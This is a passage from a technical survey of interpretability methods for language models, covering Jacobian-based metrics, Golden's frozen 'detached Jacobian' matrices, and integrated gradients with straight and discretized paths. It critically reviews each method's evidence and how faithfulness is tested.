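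The equivalence could have been lost at several points. The steps may have drifted, limiting the vectors moves them again, and the decoder chooses tokens whose embeddings may be far from the vectors it received. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. A second test, on a BERT model that fills in missing words, had mixed results. Among the sentences for which the model kept its original answer, SiMExp didn't lower that answer's probability.

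Benfenati and colleagues also used the metric to rank the words of a sentence by the largest eigenvalue for each word's embedding. On HateXplain, a dataset in which people marked the words that justified a label, the average cosine similarity with the human markings was 0.707. A method based on attention and gradients scored 0.700, and one based on attention alone scored 0.583. The 0.007 lead is no larger than the standard error expected from the 1,924 test sentences. Agreement with people also doesn't show that the classifier used the marked words.

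In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) used a related metric, but with the Jacobian of a small separate encoder instead of the language model's own. They computed a matrix from this Jacobian for each of BERT's token vectors, averaged the matrices over each sentence, and trained a classifier on the result. On three of four datasets, this worked better than averaging the token vectors. They included the fourth because its sentences alone don't contain the answer, and there the classifier performed at chance, as expected.

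However, an encoder with random weights already beat ordinary averaging. Training the encoder added only about two points to the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100. The classifier also received 2,080 numbers per sentence from the averaged matrices, compared with 768 from the averaged vectors, which may account for some of the improvement. The result supports this way of averaging more than any particular claim about the geometry of BERT.

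### Why most directions have no effect

Suppose that a BERT classifier has two outputs and receives ten tokens. Its input has $10 \times 768 = 7{,}680$ coordinates, so $J$ has two rows and 7,680 columns. A matrix with two rows has rank at most two, which leaves at least

$$7{,}680 - 2 = 7{,}678$$

independent directions in which a small change has no first-order effect. If the outputs are two probabilities that sum to one, the number is at least 7,679.

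A random nudge therefore typically has at most $\sqrt{2/7{,}680}$, or 1.6 percent, of the effect of the best nudge of the same length. This may partly explain why models tolerate random changes to their inputs so well, while an optimiser can find soft prompts that change their behaviour completely.

The fact that a model ignores nearly every direction is consistent with *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, which proved that different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states. That theorem covers only the finitely many texts, and moving along an ineffective direction turns the token embeddings into vectors that match no token. In the toy model, infinitely many vectors give the same prediction as "river", but the curve they form doesn't pass through "bank" or "money", so all three tokens give different predictions.

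Another difference is that the theorem is about the last hidden state of a GPT-type model, whereas Benfenati and colleagues look at a classifier's final answer. A hidden state with 768 coordinates can respond to many more input directions than two class scores can, but with ten input tokens, at least 6,912 of the 7,680 directions still have no effect on it.

When numbers are rounded, some long texts must share a hidden state because there are more texts than possible states. A classifier's output has so few possible values that even some short texts must share one. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{44}$ texts of ten tokens, but a 32-bit floating-point number can take only about a billion values between 0 and 1.

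Many of the remaining directions have a weak effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle to the last layer for each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Its texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, program code and poems. The paper fitted power laws to the largest singular values. A power law falls off gradually, so there may be no clear boundary between the directions that matter and the rest.

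### Freezing a model at one input

An ordinary Jacobian is used to predict how the output changes when the input changes, not to calculate the output itself. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) modifies the calculation to produce a "detached Jacobian", a set of matrices that give the whole output when multiplied by the input.

Many language models use the activation function SiLU, also called Swish, which is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the function's value is $2 \times 0.881 = 1.762$. Holding the sigmoid fixed at 0.881 turns the function into multiplication by 0.881, which gives exactly the right value at 2. The true derivative is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises as $x$ rises. Multiplying 2 by 1.091 gives 2.182, which is 0.420 too high, so the equation of the tangent line must also subtract 0.420.

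| Input | SiLU | Frozen coefficient | Tangent line at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The frozen coefficient removes the constant but gives the wrong slope, so it predicts the effect of a small change less accurately than the tangent line does.

Golden does the same thing throughout a transformer, holding the gates in the feed-forward steps, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values for one text. With these fixed, every remaining operation is linear, and the last hidden state is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

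$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i.$$

This requires a model whose layers add no constant vectors, which is true of many current models.

For the text "river bank" in the toy model, freezing the attention weights at one half gives the correct state, 0.5 times "river" plus 1.5 times "bank", or (1.5, 2.5). "River" contributes (0, 1) of this. Multiplying "river" by the ordinary Jacobian would instead give (−0.5, 1.5), because the Jacobian also includes the effect of a change to "river" on the attention weights.

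On Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the reconstructed outputs had a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers. The later published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), reduced the error to below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. Since the error shrinks as precision increases, it probably comes from rounding alone.

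This accuracy confirms that the calculation is correct, but it says little about whether the matrices explain the model. For any function and any nonzero input $x$ with output $y$, the matrix

$$\frac{y\, x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

also turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, and it contains no information about how the function works. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights and attention. Still, different choices of what to freeze would give different matrices with the same perfect score. A gated unit multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, for example, and one could freeze either.

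### What the frozen matrices contain

Golden studied the matrices through their singular vectors, using the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Llama 3.2 3B continued the prompt with "most". For this model, the output directions decoded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. In the larger Qwen 3 14B, the early layers gave unintelligible tokens, while later layers gave "highway" and "exit", and then "coast", "span" and "deck".

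In a comparison on 100 short phrases, Qwen 3 4B's output directions often included non-English words. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Llama's directions were mostly English. All these readings use the nearest tokens or the unembedding matrix, so they share the limitations of other attempts to translate vectors into single tokens.

Golden also concludes from the stable rank that the models work in very few dimensions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the first token of the phrases, it averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank this close to 1 shows that one direction is much stronger than the rest, but there can still be many others. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.5 has a stable rank of only 1.25.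 Weak directions can also be important, as Xu found for the unembedding matrix.

The matrices hold only for the text they come from, because another text changes the attention weights, the gates and the normalisation. Changing one word may alter the matrices slightly or greatly, and the method gives no way to tell which. Golden's published version therefore replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". It also argues that the region around an input hardly matters, because a language model only ever receives the embeddings of tokens. That is reasonable for analysing a single prediction. But finding out whether the word "Marin" mattered requires predicting the output without it, and the frozen matrices leave out every effect that passes through attention weights, gates or normalisation.

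In one experiment, Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's hidden states. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon.

Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures real meaning. But if one of the matrix's singular values is much larger than the rest, the matrix turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector. The experiment would then amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector, which researchers already knew could steer a model. With only three examples, it is hard to tell whether the matrix does anything more.

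### Adding up derivatives along a path

A derivative can also understate a word's importance when the output has levelled off. The sigmoid function has a slope of only 0.00005 at 10, although moving the input from 10 to 0 would halve its value. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by averaging derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

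$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

$F$ is a single number, such as the score of the predicted class. The baseline is meant to represent missing information, and for text it is often the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused positions. A word's share of the prediction is the sum of the values for all coordinates of its embedding. The words' shares always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For the sigmoid with a baseline of 0, the method correctly gives the input 10 a share of about 0.5.

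Completeness fixes the sum of the words' shares, but how that sum is divided depends on the path. Suppose the output is the product $ab$ of one number from each of two words, and both numbers go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, each word gets one half. If $a$ reaches 1 before $b$ starts to move, the first word gets 0 and the second gets 1. The shares add up to 1 in both cases.

With text, the straight line changes every word at once, so halfway along it each word's vector is a blend of its own and the padding token's. The model can process these blends but was not trained on them. In experiments that mixed the vectors of two fruit words, a model's answers sometimes fell outside the range of its answers for the two words. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models because most of the path is far from any real input.

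The path can also cross a region where the output barely changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example in which the derivatives are zero along the whole path, so every share is zero. Completeness implies that this can only happen when the baseline and the input have the same output. The example therefore suggests a problem with the baseline more than with the path, because the baseline doesn't work as a neutral comparison for that input.

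### Paths that stay closer to words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that goes from word to word. The method starts at the input word and picks a suitable word from its nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It then adjusts any coordinate of that word's vector that falls outside the range between the input and the baseline, because the sum that approximates the integral needs each coordinate to move in only one direction. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the chosen word's original vector.

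The adjustment moves the points on the path closer to tokens, though they are still not tokens. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227 on a set of film reviews. To test the explanations, Sanyal and Ren masked the 20 percent of words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log probability of the predicted class fell. The new paths did better than straight lines in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

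Whether closeness to words explains the improvement is less clear. The correlation between closeness and quality averaged 0.32, but it ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. Sanyal and Ren also tried choosing the words at random from the whole vocabulary, and for DistilBERT this gave most of the benefit:

| Path | Change in log probability, IMDB | Change in log probability, Rotten Tomatoes |
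|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Through random words | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| Through chosen nearby words | −0.878 | −0.501 |

(More negative is better.) Because a path through random words has no sensible meaning, much of the gain may come from something else about the bent paths, such as the points where the derivatives are taken.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes a compromise that places evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for a word near each one. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) kept the straight line for its RoBERTa model because Sanyal and Ren's results for RoBERTa showed no consistent improvement from changing it.

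Another way to choose a path is to use the pullback metric, which is built from the model's Jacobian. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, integrate along the shortest path under this metric. They prove that only such paths rule out a kind of cancellation in which positive and negative contributions of the same feature offset each other. But this doesn't solve the problem with text, because a metric based only on the Jacobian doesn't keep the path near words. Moving in directions that don't change the model's output adds no length to the path, however far it goes from the embedding table.

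### Do these methods find the words that matter?

Recent evaluations of integrated gradients have produced mixed results. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found it the most reliable of the three gradient methods it tried on language models and on models that also process images. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on HateXplain the method identified openly toxic words but missed others that mattered only in context. Masking the toxic words lowers the classifier's accuracy a lot, so a method can do well on a masking test even if its explanation is incomplete.

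*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) combined integrated gradients with frozen attention weights, much as Golden does, to find which words influence a part of a hidden state. Freezing the weights made the results look more plausible, but the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token, and the paper advises using them with caution.

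The disagreement is partly about how to test an attribution. Most tests remove or mask the highest-ranked words and measure the change in the output, but the result depends on how the test removes them, as *ICE* (2026) found across seven models and six languages. The ranking of methods also varied. Gradients scored higher than attention on faithfulness for one model in French (73.4 to 59.6 percent), but attention was slightly ahead for another model in German (82.7 to 80.4 percent).

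When a test removes only part of each word's information, a method can also score better just because its attribution scores leave more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of information.

A text with words removed may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, so these tests can have the same weakness as the straight line between embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that derivatives measure changes much smaller than the ones people care about, while removing words creates inputs the model was not trained on. Its solution is to train the model on texts with masked words, as diffusion language models do, so that a missing word is a normal input. Most current language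 models predict the next token from unmasked text and have not learned to treat any input vector as an absent word.
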